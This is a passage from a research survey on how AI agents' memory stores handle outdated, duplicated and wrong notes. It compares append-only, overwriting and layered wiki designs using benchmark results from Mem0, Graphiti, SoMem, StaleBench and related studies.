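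The writer also can't know what people will ask later. *Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that sets a policy in March, revises it in June and reverses it in September, each time in a new document. A system that extracts facts may record the policy but drop the reason for the change, its conditions and who approved it. Someone who asks in November why the policy changed needs those details.

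Yehia and colleagues' system, Mem++, stores each document whole with its date, and no model rewrites or summarizes it. When a question concerns a past date, the system searches only documents written by that date. The researchers tested it on 73 questions about a fictional organization. The table shows scores out of 100, with GPT-4.1 mini answering the questions.

| System | All questions | Replaced decisions | Contradictions |
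|---|---|---|---|
| Mem++ | 57.6 | 67.7 | 47.2 |
| Ordinary search over chunks of the documents | 55.0 | 66.1 | 75.4 |
| A-Mem, which rewrites documents as linked notes | 44.5 | 58.3 | 43.5 |
| Mem0, which extracts, updates and deletes facts | 36.9 | 40.8 | 52.8 |

The two systems that keep the original text have the best overall scores. But Mem++ scores only slightly higher than ordinary search overall, and much lower on contradictions. The results therefore support keeping the documents more than they support Mem++'s way of choosing between them.

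Yehia and colleagues also tried an optional step that merges restatements and marks older conflicting documents as superseded. The overall score fell from 57.0 to 55.6, with a different model answering. They take this as support for leaving the choice to the reader, but their search ignores the superseded marks, so the test can't show whether the marks would help a system that used them.

Sometimes a reader needs to know about the change itself. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) gives the example of a user who moves from New York to San Francisco. If the user later mentions their old neighborhood, an assistant that has only the current city stored will look for it in the wrong city.

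The last argument for keeping everything applies when many agents write to the same store. Each revision of a page needs the text that the previous one produced, as *MemForest* (2026) points out, so agents revising the same page have to take turns. Agents adding separate notes don't have to wait, but they give up having a single page that is ready to read.

Keeping separate notes also prevents a writer with less authority from undoing a decision. If the latest statement always overwrites the earlier one, a colleague's proposal can replace an approved policy. Yehia and colleagues see this as a weakness of systems designed for conversations, where one person is usually updating facts about their own life.

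### Mem0's change of design

In April 2026, Mem0 removed the step in its memory layer where a model chose whether to add, update or delete facts. The new version extracts facts in one model call and adds them. The company said that updates sometimes erased important details, deletions sometimes removed information that mattered later, and comparing new facts with old ones was slow. It also argues that a model does better when it can focus on understanding the conversation. Median extraction time fell from about two seconds to one.

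Mem0 still skips a new note if the store already contains exactly the same text, according to *Updates and Conflicts*, a guide from MemoryPlugin, another maker of memory software. But it would keep both "The service runs in Paris" and "Paris hosts the service".

Mem0 reported large gains on two tests of memory for long conversations, from 71.4 to 91.6 on LoCoMo and from 67.8 to 93.4 on LongMemEval. The table breaks down the LongMemEval result by question type, using Mem0's published percentages and the number of questions of each type in the test.

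| Question type | Questions | Old version | New version | Additional correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user said in one session | 70 | 94.3% | 97.1% | 2 |
| What the assistant said in one session | 56 | 46.4% | 100.0% | 30 |
| User preferences | 30 | 76.7% | 96.7% | 6 |
| Facts that changed | 78 | 79.5% | 96.2% | 13 |
| Dates and order of events | 133 | 51.1% | 93.2% | 56 |
| Facts spread over several sessions | 133 | 70.7% | 86.5% | 21 |
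| All | 500 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 128 |

These gains can't be credited to add-only writing alone, because Mem0 changed several other things in the same release. Mem0's *Platform*, a migration guide for customers of its hosted service, lists them. The new version stores what the assistant said on equal terms with what the user said, whereas the old one often ignored the assistant. Search used to rely only on similarity of meaning, but it now also compares keywords and ranks notes higher if they mention the same people, places or things as the question. Mem0 also changed the minimum score for search results, although the old minimum is given as 0.3 in one version of its guides and as none in another.

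The change in what Mem0 stores probably explains most of the 30 additional correct answers about the assistant's statements. If the old version never recorded a statement, a rule against overwriting couldn't have preserved it. The questions about changed facts test the new writing rule most directly, and they account for only 13 of the 128 additional correct answers. The largest gain, on dates and order, could come from keeping old facts, from better search, or from how the new version writes dates into its notes. Mem0 credits the gains on similar LoCoMo questions to add-only writing and entity matching together.

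An ablation, a test that changes or removes one part and keeps the rest fixed, could separate these causes. Mem0 could test every combination of old and new writing rules with old and new search, storing the assistant's statements in all four cases. It hasn't published such a test. Mem0's *Benchmarking Token Efficient Memory Algorithm* attributes the scores to particular parts of the design but doesn't report results with any of them removed.

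Mem0's most relevant test is of a later feature that uses time when ranking notes. Mem0 reports that the feature raised accuracy on LoCoMo from 82.7% to 91.8% when the reader model received the 50 highest-ranked notes. Both versions only added notes, so accuracy can rise by nine points without revising or deleting any.

*StaleBench* independently compares two open-source releases, one that still updates and deletes entries and one that only adds them. The test used 150 changing facts, with the same small model as reader. In a harder version, later statements shortened names, for example from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard".

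| Mem0 release | Correct answers, full names | Correct answers, shortened names |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.118, updates and deletes | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| 2.0.11, only adds | 62.7% | 58.0% |

Neither release is better in both conditions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of add-only writing, since the releases also differ in other ways, and Mem0's published scores come from its hosted service, which has features the open-source version lacks. But if add-only writing caused most of a 20-point gain, we would expect the add-only release to have a more consistent advantage here.

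*User as Code* (Li, 2026) provides better evidence for the writing rule, using a different system. The system keeps a list of facts that it never overwrites, and periodically organizes the whole list into program code that describes the user. On LoCoMo, this scored 12.3 points higher than a version that rewrote the code incrementally. The result suggests that repeated rewriting loses information, although Li's system also keeps an organized version on top of its list.

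### Validity intervals in Graphiti

Graphiti, the engine behind a memory product called Zep, stores facts as links in a graph and gives each one a validity interval, the period during which it was true. When a new fact arrives, a language model judges whether it contradicts an existing one. If it does, ordinary code ends the old fact's interval when the new fact's begins. MemoryPlugin's guide stresses using code for this step, since a model may get dates wrong that a simple comparison would get right.

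Suppose the invoicing service started in Frankfurt on 10 January and then moved three times, and the agent heard about two of the moves a few days late.

| Region | True from | True until | End recorded on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 10 January | 1 March | 2 March |
| Dublin | 1 March | 1 June | 4 June |
| Stockholm | 1 June | 1 September | 1 September |
| Paris | 1 September | still open | |

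To find the region at time t, the system looks for the fact with

true from ≤ t < true until,

treating an open interval as having no end. For an outage on 15 April, this gives Dublin. For today, it gives Paris. The last column answers a different question. If an agent sent a repair request to the Dublin team on 2 June, the request was wrong, but the store still listed Dublin as current that day. The date on which the agent recorded the end explains the mistake.

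The dates also keep older information from replacing newer facts. Suppose that in October an agent finds a July announcement that places the service in Oslo. The model may judge that Oslo contradicts Paris, but the code closes an existing interval only if it began before the new fact's start date. The Paris interval began in September, so it stays open. The system also has to give Oslo an end date, or both regions will appear current.

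This is a form of superseding, since it changes the old entry but keeps its text. Only some of the reconciliation happens on reading, because Graphiti, like ERASE, has to find the contradicted fact and judge the conflict when the new fact arrives. If it misses the Frankfurt note, both regions stay marked as current.

An error does less harm in a system that keeps everything than in one that deletes, but it can still mislead readers. Qin and Lu point out that Graphiti settles conflicts by date and has no way to record an open dispute. If a mistaken report has a later date, Graphiti will therefore mark a true fact as no longer valid.

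The intervals also help only if the search uses them. In the *StaleBench* tests, Graphiti closed the old fact in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search didn't use the intervals, and the first fact it returned was current for 34.7% of questions. When the search put valid facts first, using the same store, this rose to 83.3%, and the share of correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%.

### Preserving failed paths

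Old notes in a shared wiki may record failed attempts. Saboia Moreira and Sweet (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, argue that agents and people should keep these notes visible, because publications and shared code usually leave failures out and later researchers repeat them. In their wiki template, contributors may add and amend pages but not delete them. When a later result contradicts a page, the contributor writes a new page and adds a note to the old page pointing to the new one.

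In one of their cases, two researchers and their coding agents were building a program to answer questions from company websites. The wiki recorded that the program had answered all 20 questions in each of two experiments. One researcher later noticed an answer that relied on the model's prior knowledge instead of the website. A check of the saved results showed that the program had also counted replies such as "not visible on this page" as answers. Only 14 answers in the first experiment and 12 in the second had any supporting evidence. After a fix, the program answered 18 questions in each.

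The wiki keeps all three sets of figures. Someone who saw only the final 18 wouldn't learn that the original measure was faulty, and might use it again. Saboia Moreira and Sweet contrast this with another wiki design, LLM Wiki v2, which replaces stale claims. They think replacing claims makes a page clearer for current readers, but keeping the old ones lets later readers learn from the mistakes.

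The argument is strong for records of failed attempts, which remain true, but weaker for the claim that the program answered all 20 questions, which was never true. The saved answer to each question made the audit possible, but an archive or version history could have kept those answers without leaving the false figure on the page. However, an agent about to repeat a failed approach has no reason to look in an archive. A short note on the current page about what failed, with a link to the details, would solve both problems. Saboia Moreira and Sweet haven't compared their wiki with other ways of keeping records, so their cases show that contributors can preserve failures, but not how much this helps later work.

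### When everything depends on ranking

If nobody removes old notes, the search has to find the current one among a growing number of similar ones. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a graph-based memory system, reports 39 errors on questions about updated facts. In 36 of them, the system had stored the right notes but didn't include them in the ten results it gave the model answering the question. One question was about a man's latest health status. The system had stored a change from "Excellent" to "Poor", but the search returned an earlier change from "Good" to "Excellent", and the model gave a positive answer.

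*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) recommends overwriting facts that people revise, such as addresses, settings and schedules. Mem0 calls updated facts the hardest category for a system that only adds. Its new version scored 35.7 out of 100 on resolving contradictions in the BEAM benchmark's million-token histories, the lowest of ten categories. Mem0 gives no score for its old version, which overwrote facts, so overwriting might have done no better.

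Supporters of keeping everything answer that developers should improve the ranking instead of deleting notes. Mem0's *The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm Now Has Temporal Reasoning* (2026) describes two ways to do this, neither of which removes notes from the store. The first detects whether a question concerns the past, present or future, and ranks notes with matching dates higher. The second, an optional feature called Memory Decay, multiplies the score of recently used notes by up to 1.5 and the score of unused ones by as little as 0.3.

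Both features have limits. Mem0 lets similarity of meaning outweigh dates, so an old note that closely matches the question can still rank first. Memory Decay treats lack of use as a sign of age, but instructions for restoring a failed database may go unused for years and still be current. After Mem0 added these features, its score on LongMemEval's updated facts fell from 96.2% to 93.6%, but that is a difference of two questions, too few to show that the features did harm.

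Another answer is to give the reader each note's date, so that the ranking doesn't have to be perfect. *StaleBench* tests this with two stores that always return the same note first, but only one includes older versions of the same fact among its other results. Without dates, a small model answered 98.3% of questions correctly from the clean results but only 32.7% from the mixed ones. When the researcher added the year to each note, the model scored 98.3% on both. Without dates, GLM-4.6 scored 97.9% on the clean results and 68.4% on the mixed ones. With dates, it scored 97.2% and 95.7%.

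The strongest evidence for read-time reconciliation is a test in which putting a date on each note removed nearly all of the harm from keeping old versions. But the facts in that test had only about two values each on average. In Qin and Lu's test, a smaller reader still made many mistakes with numbered reports once objects had moved several times. Dates also have to be correct and reach the reader, and neither Mem0 release in *StaleBench* returned the dates between which a fact was true.

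Mem0's hosted service has since begun settling some conflicts when it writes notes. It links notes about the same changing fact, such as a person's employer, and gives the old note an end date when a new one supersedes it, much as Graphiti does. According to Mem0's *Temporal Reasoning*, the open-source version lacks the time-aware ranking that uses dates.

### Notes that have to go

Some information should be deleted even if it has a clear end date. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) gives the examples of a password the user has replaced and a customer's details after a legal request for erasure. The paper's tests of forgetting include 385 difficult cases. A system passes a case only if the ten notes it returns contain the text that should remain and omit the text that should be gone. MemPalace, which keeps everything word for word and cannot delete, passed none of them.

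A store that follows this view therefore still needs a delete command, and Mem0 kept one. But its agents no longer decide for themselves to delete an old fact while recording a new one.

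## The case for fixed sources with an edited summary on top

On the third view, a knowledge base should have two layers. The lower layer holds raw records that agents never change, such as documents, messages and logs of past tasks. The upper layer holds pages that agents write from those records and revise freely. If an edit goes wrong, an agent can rewrite the page from the records.

For the invoicing service, the lower layer would hold the announcements of its three moves, and the upper layer would hold one page that gives Paris as the current region. If an agent misread the September announcement and changed every other service's region to Paris too, the lower layer would still hold the records of where those services run, so a later agent could restore the page.

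### Karpathy's LLM wiki

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described the best-known version of this design in *LLM Wiki* (2026), a short text that people can paste into a coding agent. He objects that ordinary document search makes the model piece the same facts together again for every question. A wiki lets the model do that work once and then keep the result current.

The design combines fixed sources, wiki pages that the model writes and owns, and a schema file of rules for maintaining those pages. When a new source arrives, the agent writes a summary page, updates the index, revises the pages that the source affects and adds a line to an append-only log. One source might touch 10 to 15 pages. The user also occasionally asks for a "lint" pass, named after programs that check code for mistakes. The agent looks for contradictions, claims that newer sources have superseded, pages that nothing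 links to and missing cross-references.

Karpathy argues that people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the value. He puts the effort of maintaining a wiki with a model at "near zero" because models don't get bored.

The schema can strongly influence whether an agent revises or adds. *Karpathy's LLM Wiki as Agent Memory* (Jones, 2026) describes a wiki of conference speakers, sessions and trends. Under its rules, the agent should update existing pages, avoid duplicates and let stale trends fade. Jones finds the pattern practical but doesn't measure how often the agent follows the rules. Karpathy's text is a proposal and contains no tests either, but two research teams have built and tested similar systems.

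### The Error Book

*Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another system called LLM-Wiki, built at Tencent. For each new passage, a model selects up to five existing pages and writes updates to the wiki. Code then checks the structure of the result, and a model checks its content against the sources.

The system records errors in a file called the Error Book. Suppose a page links to a "Paris operations team" page that doesn't exist. The system traces the error to the model's assumption that the page existed, which it made without checking the index. It then adds a rule to the instructions for later batches against linking to pages missing from the index. It rechecks the affected pages periodically and closes the Error Book entry once the error is gone.

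After every batch, code fixes dead links, formatting and index errors. Less often, a model works on problems that need judgment, such as unsupported facts and contradictions. Repairs can introduce new errors, so the system finishes with three rounds in which code and model repairs alternate.

The table shows what share of the detected errors each type made up in wikis built from four collections of documents.

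| Error | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | AuthTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead links | 63.8% | 62.5% | 55.8% | 29.1% |
| Malformed source references | 20.5% | 18.9% | 22.3% | 28.5% |
| Facts the source doesn't support | 5.8% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Changes to pages the model hadn't selected | 3.5% | 3.6% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Incomplete pages | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 9.1% |
| Index doesn't match the files | 2.2% | 2.5% | 8.2% | 10.9% |
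| Contradictions between pages | 1.9% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 7.3% |

Most of these are clerical errors, which code can find and often fix with little effort. But the system checks only a sample of pages for contradictions, so the true share of contradictions is probably higher.

The questions in the first three collections require combining facts from several documents. LLM-Wiki beat the strongest competing system on all three, by 2 to 8 points out of 100 on a measure of how closely answers match the expected ones. Without the Error Book, its scores fell by 3.4 to 4.0 points. That test switched off the rules and both kinds of repair together, so the gain might come mostly from working links. On AuthTrace, LLM-Wiki did best overall but scored lower than another system on questions about a single document (76.0% against 78.3%), which Ming and colleagues attribute to its pages sometimes leaving out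 fine details.

None of these collections changed during the test. The results show that a model can keep a large wiki in working order, but they provide little evidence about stale notes, which the researchers leave to future work.

### SoMem

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar design on conversations, where facts do change. Its system, SoMem, archives every message unchanged. An agent writes topic pages from the messages and can split, regroup or revise those pages. Each statement has a date and a link to the messages behind it. A page on someone's work might say that they joined company A in May and moved to company B in August, with a separate source for each.

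SoMem holds the agent's edits in a staging area while code checks that the archive is unchanged, the pages have the right structure, the dates are valid, and every link and source reference points to something that exists. If an edit fails, the earlier version stays in place. If it passes, code installs it and rebuilds a timeline, a graph of links and a list of recent notes, so the agent never has to update the same fact in several places.

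The table compares SoMem with other methods, all using the same model, GPT-6 Luna. Scores are out of 100, and BEAM gives partial credit.

| Method | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | LongMemEval, changed facts | BEAM | BEAM, changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoMem | 89.0 | 76.5 | 77.6 | 54.0 | 48.8 |
| E-mem, which reconstructs relevant episodes | 86.3 | 65.2 | 87.2 | 43.4 | 31.3 |
| LightMem | 78.0 | 74.5 | 91.7 | 43.5 | 42.5 |
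| Mem0 | 80.3 | 72.8 | 91.0 | 49.0 | 58.8 |
| Whole history, no store | 84.2 | 65.8 | 92.3 | 50.9 | 50.0 |

SoMem has the best overall score on each test, but it does worse than Mem0 on changed facts in both tests that report them. This weakens the case for the design, since its main attraction is that agents can revise pages safely. The weaker scores may be because readers search the archive as well as the pages, so an old message can still mislead them. Scores also depend heavily on the model. SoMem scored 91.0 on LongMemEval's changed facts when DeepSeek V4 Flash did both the writing and the reading.

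Fu and colleagues also hid parts of the finished store from the reader. On LoCoMo, accuracy fell by 8.6 points without the original messages and by 2.9 points without the topic pages. The larger drop without the messages fits other evidence that raw records often work better than lessons a model has rewritten from them. The test doesn't show how often an agent used the original messages to repair a bad page, the benefit that sets this view apart.

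### Growth in the edited layer

Agents can still keep adding pages on top of fixed sources. Karpathy recommends saving good answers as new wiki pages, so answering questions also adds to the wiki. If a saved answer repeats an error from an existing page, correcting that page from its source doesn't correct the answer. Huang, Bai and colleagues report in *DeepRefine* that defects in agent-built knowledge bases compound as agents keep using them.

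Wen and Ku (2026), in *Knowledge Compounding*, treat growth as an investment. In their trial, four questions used 47,000 tokens, against 13,600 for ordinary search, but left behind a summary page and five new facts. They model the share H of needed information that the wiki already covers as

Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ + α(1 − Hᵢ)pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the chance that task i falls outside what the wiki covers and α is the rate at which the agent fills such gaps. In this formula coverage can never fall, because nothing goes out of date. If a share δ of the covered information went stale with each task, coverage would level off at αp/(αp + δ) for a constant p. With αp at 0.10 and δ at 0.05, it would stop at two thirds, however many pages the agent added.

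A size limit is one way to force pruning. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (Huerta, 2026) gives a wiki a fixed number of tokens. The system works important news into the wiki daily, drops older items to make room and periodically rebuilds the whole wiki. But it chooses what to drop by age and predicted importance, and neither shows whether a fact is still true. Links can also keep stale pages in place. *Memory as Metabolism* (2026) points out that removing a heavily linked entry leaves the pages that depend on it without support, so such entries tend to become hard to remove.

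### Scheduled clean-up and its cost

Developers increasingly leave pruning to a separate pass that runs between tasks. *Dreams*, Anthropic's documentation for a feature still in research preview, says that agents' stores accumulate duplicates, contradictions and stale entries because each write is local. A "dream" reads a store and up to 100 past sessions, then produces a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. It never changes the original, so a person can reject the result. In a busy shared store, though, the new version may lack notes that agents added to the original during the clean-up.

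A dream takes from minutes to a few hours, and its cost rises roughly with the number and length of the sessions. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) objects that the feature doesn't test whether a clean-up helps answer later questions. The paper's system, MemDream, generates likely questions and uses them to check its changes, but one cycle took about 61 model calls and 37 minutes.

Checking fewer pages takes less work. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a pass that starts from recently added records and compares each only with others about the same person or thing. A commenter on Karpathy's text similarly limits the more demanding checks to changed pages and the pages linked to them. The commenter acknowledges that this misses contradictions between two old pages that are never checked together, and runs occasional full passes to find them.

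It isn't clear that cleaning up notes improves later work. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tested coding agents on tasks that depended on details from earlier sessions. A system that cleaned up its notes between sessions, while keeping all raw records, passed 95 of 180 attempts. A system that only stored the records passed 89, a difference that could easily be chance. In a follow-up, the two systems passed 83 and 82, while agents with no memory passed 21. Many of the tasks required an exact string from an earlier session, which favors raw records, so cleaning might help more where the main problem is outdated facts.

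Karpathy's "near zero" describes the human effort better than the computing bill. Building SoMem's store and answering LoCoMo's 1,540 questions cost about $230, compared with $7 for Mem0, though discounts for repeated text would cut SoMem's bill to $96. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared a wiki with ordinary search on 13 questions about 24 research papers. The wiki was much better at connecting findings across papers, but it used about 127,000 tokens per question, compared with 6,000 for search. A search that split each question into parts closed most of the quality gap with fewer tokens than the wiki.

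### What a source link guarantees

A link lets a reader check a claim against its source, but the page may still misstate that source. SoMem's code would accept "The service runs in Oslo" with a working link to the Paris announcement. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't guarantee a page is correct or complete.

Models also choose poor links. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) gave a model only the passages it had named as the basis for its answer, then asked the question again. In roughly half of the cases, the model didn't reach the same answer.

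Even a claim that matches its citation may be wrong if the citation leads to another wiki page. In Cochran's test, one person judged 78% of the wiki's cited claims to be supported and another judged 86%, compared with 78% for ordinary search. But the wiki's citations pointed to its own pages, and the test didn't check those pages against the papers.

Omissions are harder to catch because a missing fact has no link to follow. *WiCER* (Huerta, 2026) uses the term "compilation gap" for the loss of critical facts when a model turns documents into a wiki. If a page says refunds take five days and leaves out an exception for business customers, the source still contains the exception, but a reader has no reason to look for it.

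### Where the three views part

The three views disagree on four points that evidence could help settle.

- **Harm from accumulation.** Checking old notes at every write is worth the cost only if leftover notes mislead later readers despite dates and good ranking. The layered design also needs readers to cope with old records, since its archive keeps them all.
- **Harm from rewriting.** If models lose or distort facts when they rewrite notes, that counts against revising a store's only copy and in favor of leaving notes alone. Fixed sources limit the damage, but readers who rely on the pages still get the distorted version.
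- **The origin of the habit.** A preference for adding that comes from training would follow an agent into any store, including the pages of a wiki. If the habit comes from tools and instructions, developers could change it with better commands, a fuller view of existing notes or a different schema.
- **Authority to prune.** Write-time reconciliation lets an agent that learns of a change retire other agents' notes. Keeping everything reserves deletion for special cases. The layered view lets agents prune pages but not sources, although removing a shared page still affects everyone who relies on it.

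## Whether piled-up notes make agents perform worse

Agents often perform worse as their notes pile up, but the content of the notes matters more than their number. Wrong notes can do lasting damage because agents copy the errors into new notes. Outdated notes also do serious damage, especially if they are undated. Large numbers of correct but unneeded notes seem to do much less harm if search still picks out a few good notes.

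### Copying earlier mistakes

The most direct test of adding everything comes from Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. Each note in their stores is a record of a past task, consisting of the request and what the agent did. For a new task, the agent retrieves the records with the most similar requests and uses them as examples. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by current standards, in three agents:

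- A hospital agent writes code to answer questions about patients' records. It had 2,392 tasks and read four past records for each.
- A driving agent plans a car's path over the next few seconds. It had 2,000 tasks and read one record for each.
- A network agent identifies the type of attack from traffic data. It had 1,200 tasks and read three records for each.

Every agent started with 100 or 180 examples. In one version of the test, the agent added nothing, and in another it added every record. In a third, a language model decided which records to keep, except that the hospital agent's records were judged only by its signal that it had finished. In the strictest version, the agent kept a record only if its output matched the correct answer or, for the driving agent, came close enough. The table shows how often each agent succeeded and how many records it ended up with.

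| What the agent added | Hospital | Driving | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% (100 notes) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Records a model approved | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Records that passed the strict check | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

The hospital and driving agents performed worse when they added every note than when they added none, and the network agent got three fewer answers right out of 1,200. But the size of the store can't explain this. The driving agent ended with almost the same number of notes whether the model or the strict check selected them, yet its success rate was 14 points lower with the model's selection. On hospital records, leaving out about a fifth of the notes more than doubled accuracy.

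Xiong and colleagues explain the results by what they call experience-following. The more closely a new request resembles the one in a retrieved record, the more closely the agent's output resembles the output in that record. This helps when the record is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake. If the agent then stores the result, it has two bad examples to draw on for the next similar task. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. For example, an agent that once restarted the invoicing service with the wrong settings could reuse them in every later restart.

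To measure this, they gave the driving agent the same retrieved records but with the correct path in each. When the agent had kept everything or relied on the model's selection, the gap between the ordinary and corrected runs widened over time. Under the strict check the gap narrowed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own records than with the corrected ones. With the errors gone, keeping everything and keeping the model's selection gave similar results, even though one store was nearly twice the size of the other. The harm therefore came from errors in the notes rather than the number of notes.

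However, these experiments don't test what happens when facts change and notes become stale, because a bad driving path was already bad when the agent stored it. The strict check also used correct answers that an agent wouldn't have in real use, although a test suite or a person's correction can sometimes take their place.

### Deleting notes by their results

Xiong and colleagues also tried two rules for deleting notes. One removes notes that the agent has retrieved at most once, or not at all, in the last 200 or 300 tasks. The other removes notes that led to poor results. If an agent has retrieved a note n times, and sₘ is the score of the m-th task that used it, the note goes when

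(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n ≤ β,

provided that n is at least about five. The threshold β was 0.7 for the hospital agent and 0.5 for the network agent. The driving agent used a limit on the average error instead. The table shows the results when the strict check controlled both what the agent added and how it scored later tasks.

| Notes deleted | Hospital | Driving | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9% (1,012 notes) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
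| Rarely retrieved | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Both rules | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Deleting rarely retrieved notes shrank the stores by 60% to 83% and lowered success by at most 1.5 points, so most of the notes neither helped nor hurt. Deleting notes with poor results helped all three agents. In the bottom row, a note was apparently deleted if it failed either rule. The published formula requires it to fail both, but that would have left larger stores than either rule alone, and the stores in that row are smaller.

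Deleting by results depends on a reliable judge. When a language model scored the tasks, this kind of deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% and the driving agent's success from 37.0% to 34.0%. The hospital agent gained less than a point. An agent without a good way to check its work might do better deleting only what it never uses, or nothing at all.

In the conference version of *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on records that look correct but make poor examples. A check made when a record is saved would let these through. They suggest using the results of later tasks to label the quality of the records the agent retrieved, without extra evaluation. This works only if something already checks those tasks, as automated tests often do for code.

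### More notes, all of them true

True facts can also interfere with each other. Lee and colleagues tested this with the state-tracking sentences in *MINTEval*. They questioned each system after every five facts and counted only questions answerable from those facts.

| Method | Up to 10 facts | 21–30 | 51–80 | 81 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history, no store | 98% | 83% | 64% | 44% |
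| Ordinary search | 70% | 54% | 36% | 26% |
| HippoRAG, a graph-based search | 78% | 22% | 10% | 6% |
| Mem-α | 95% | 69% | 48% | 41% |
| MemAgent | 84% | 71% | 53% | 51% |

The longest of these histories has only about 900 tokens, so a model can easily read all of it. But the facts resemble each other, and each new one makes the right one harder to pick out, an effect psychologists call interference.

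But the questions also get harder as the history grows. One question is about Daniel's sixteenth most recent location, which would be impossible to ask after only ten facts. Between the shortest and longest histories, accuracy on questions about earlier states fell from 94% to 9% for the model reading everything, and from 83% to 20% for Mem-α. Deleting old facts wouldn't help with these questions, because the old facts contain the answers.

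Lee and colleagues also inserted one, three or five irrelevant sentences between the facts. Accuracy generally fell as more were added. Ordinary search did worst when the sentences came from novels, which it often returned instead of the facts. For Mem-α and the model reading everything, it made little difference whether the sentences came from novels or imitated the facts. Adding more irrelevant notes can therefore lower accuracy, but part of that harm comes from search, and better ranking should reduce it.

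When Lee and colleagues added a date and time to both the facts and the questions, accuracy fell much less for states further back in the history. Some of the benefit may come from easier matching, since the question included the date to look for. Matching by date wouldn't be possible if someone asked which region the invoicing service ran in two moves ago, instead of where it ran during an outage on 15 April.

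The strongest results came from giving Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the entire history, which let it answer more than 80% of questions about single values correctly, far more than any search or memory system in the comparison. The same approach came last with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at 21.0% across all questions. Lee and colleagues had limited that model's context to 65,000 tokens, less than a quarter of the average dialogue history, so it couldn't have read most histories in full. Gemini had room for a million tokens. A capable model can evidently handle a history full of outdated values if it sees the whole history, but it then has to read hundreds of thousands of tokens for each question.

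The systems that selected or condensed the history often lost the answer. On the Wikipedia material, four of them had the necessary evidence in their notes or search results for only 58.3% of questions. Errors in answering lowered the score by a further 25.2 points.

None of these experiments isolates exact duplicates, which probably do harm mainly by taking up places in the search results. If a search returns five notes, five copies of the note about Paris would leave no room for the outage contacts. Near-duplicates are harder to remove safely. When Lee and colleagues tested SimpleMem, which condenses notes and avoids repetition, it scored 67.7% on state tracking but only 12.7% on Wikipedia revisions. They attribute the low score partly to SimpleMem treating successive revisions as repetition, which can lose the few words that differ.

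### An old value beside the new one

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of an outdated note using 74 questions about facts that had changed once. In one condition, the model received the current fact and three unrelated ones. In the other, the outdated version replaced one of the unrelated facts. Every fact had a number, and the instructions explained that higher numbers were newer.

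Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered every question correctly when the current fact appeared with only unrelated facts. When an outdated version of the fact was present, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated value.

Retrieving more text made this worse. When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a set of 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the retrieved text always included the current fact. Accuracy fell from 25.7% to 12.2% on the 74 questions whose answer also had an outdated version, and from 100% to 88.5% on the other 26, a loss of three answers. Extra notes lowered accuracy somewhat even without outdated versions, but outdated notes accounted for most of the errors.

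The test probably exaggerates the problem, because the older facts were often true in the real world and the newer ones were invented. One question is who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The old note gives Pierre Beaumarchais, the actual author, and the new one gives Thomas Kyd, so a model may fall back on what it learned in training. Training can't be the whole explanation, since both models accepted the invented facts whenever the old notes were absent. Poikarayil and colleagues suggest reversing the order of the facts, or using unfamiliar names, to separate the effect of training from that of the old notes.

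*StaleBench* largely avoids this difficulty because its facts actually changed between 2010 and 2020. Without notes, the two models tested gave the current value for only 8.8% and 24.4% of the facts. A search by similarity of meaning ranked an outdated note first for 53% of the 468 questions. The models then answered from the top five results, with or without the year on each note.

| Notes the model received | Current note ranked first | Small model, no dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | Small model, dates | GLM-4.6, dates |
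|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest matches | 46.4% | 55.8% | 61.1% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| Closest matches, newest moved to the top | 92.5% | 32.9% | 67.7% | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Old versions removed without error | 97.9% | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 97.4% |

Better ranking alone did not reliably fix the problem. Moving the newest note to the top doubled the share of searches that ranked a current note first, but it left the small model 22.9 points less accurate than plain search. When the researcher reversed the order of the notes, the same method beat plain search by 13.9 points, so the model seems to have been sensitive to order. In either order, the model still reads notes that contradict each other.

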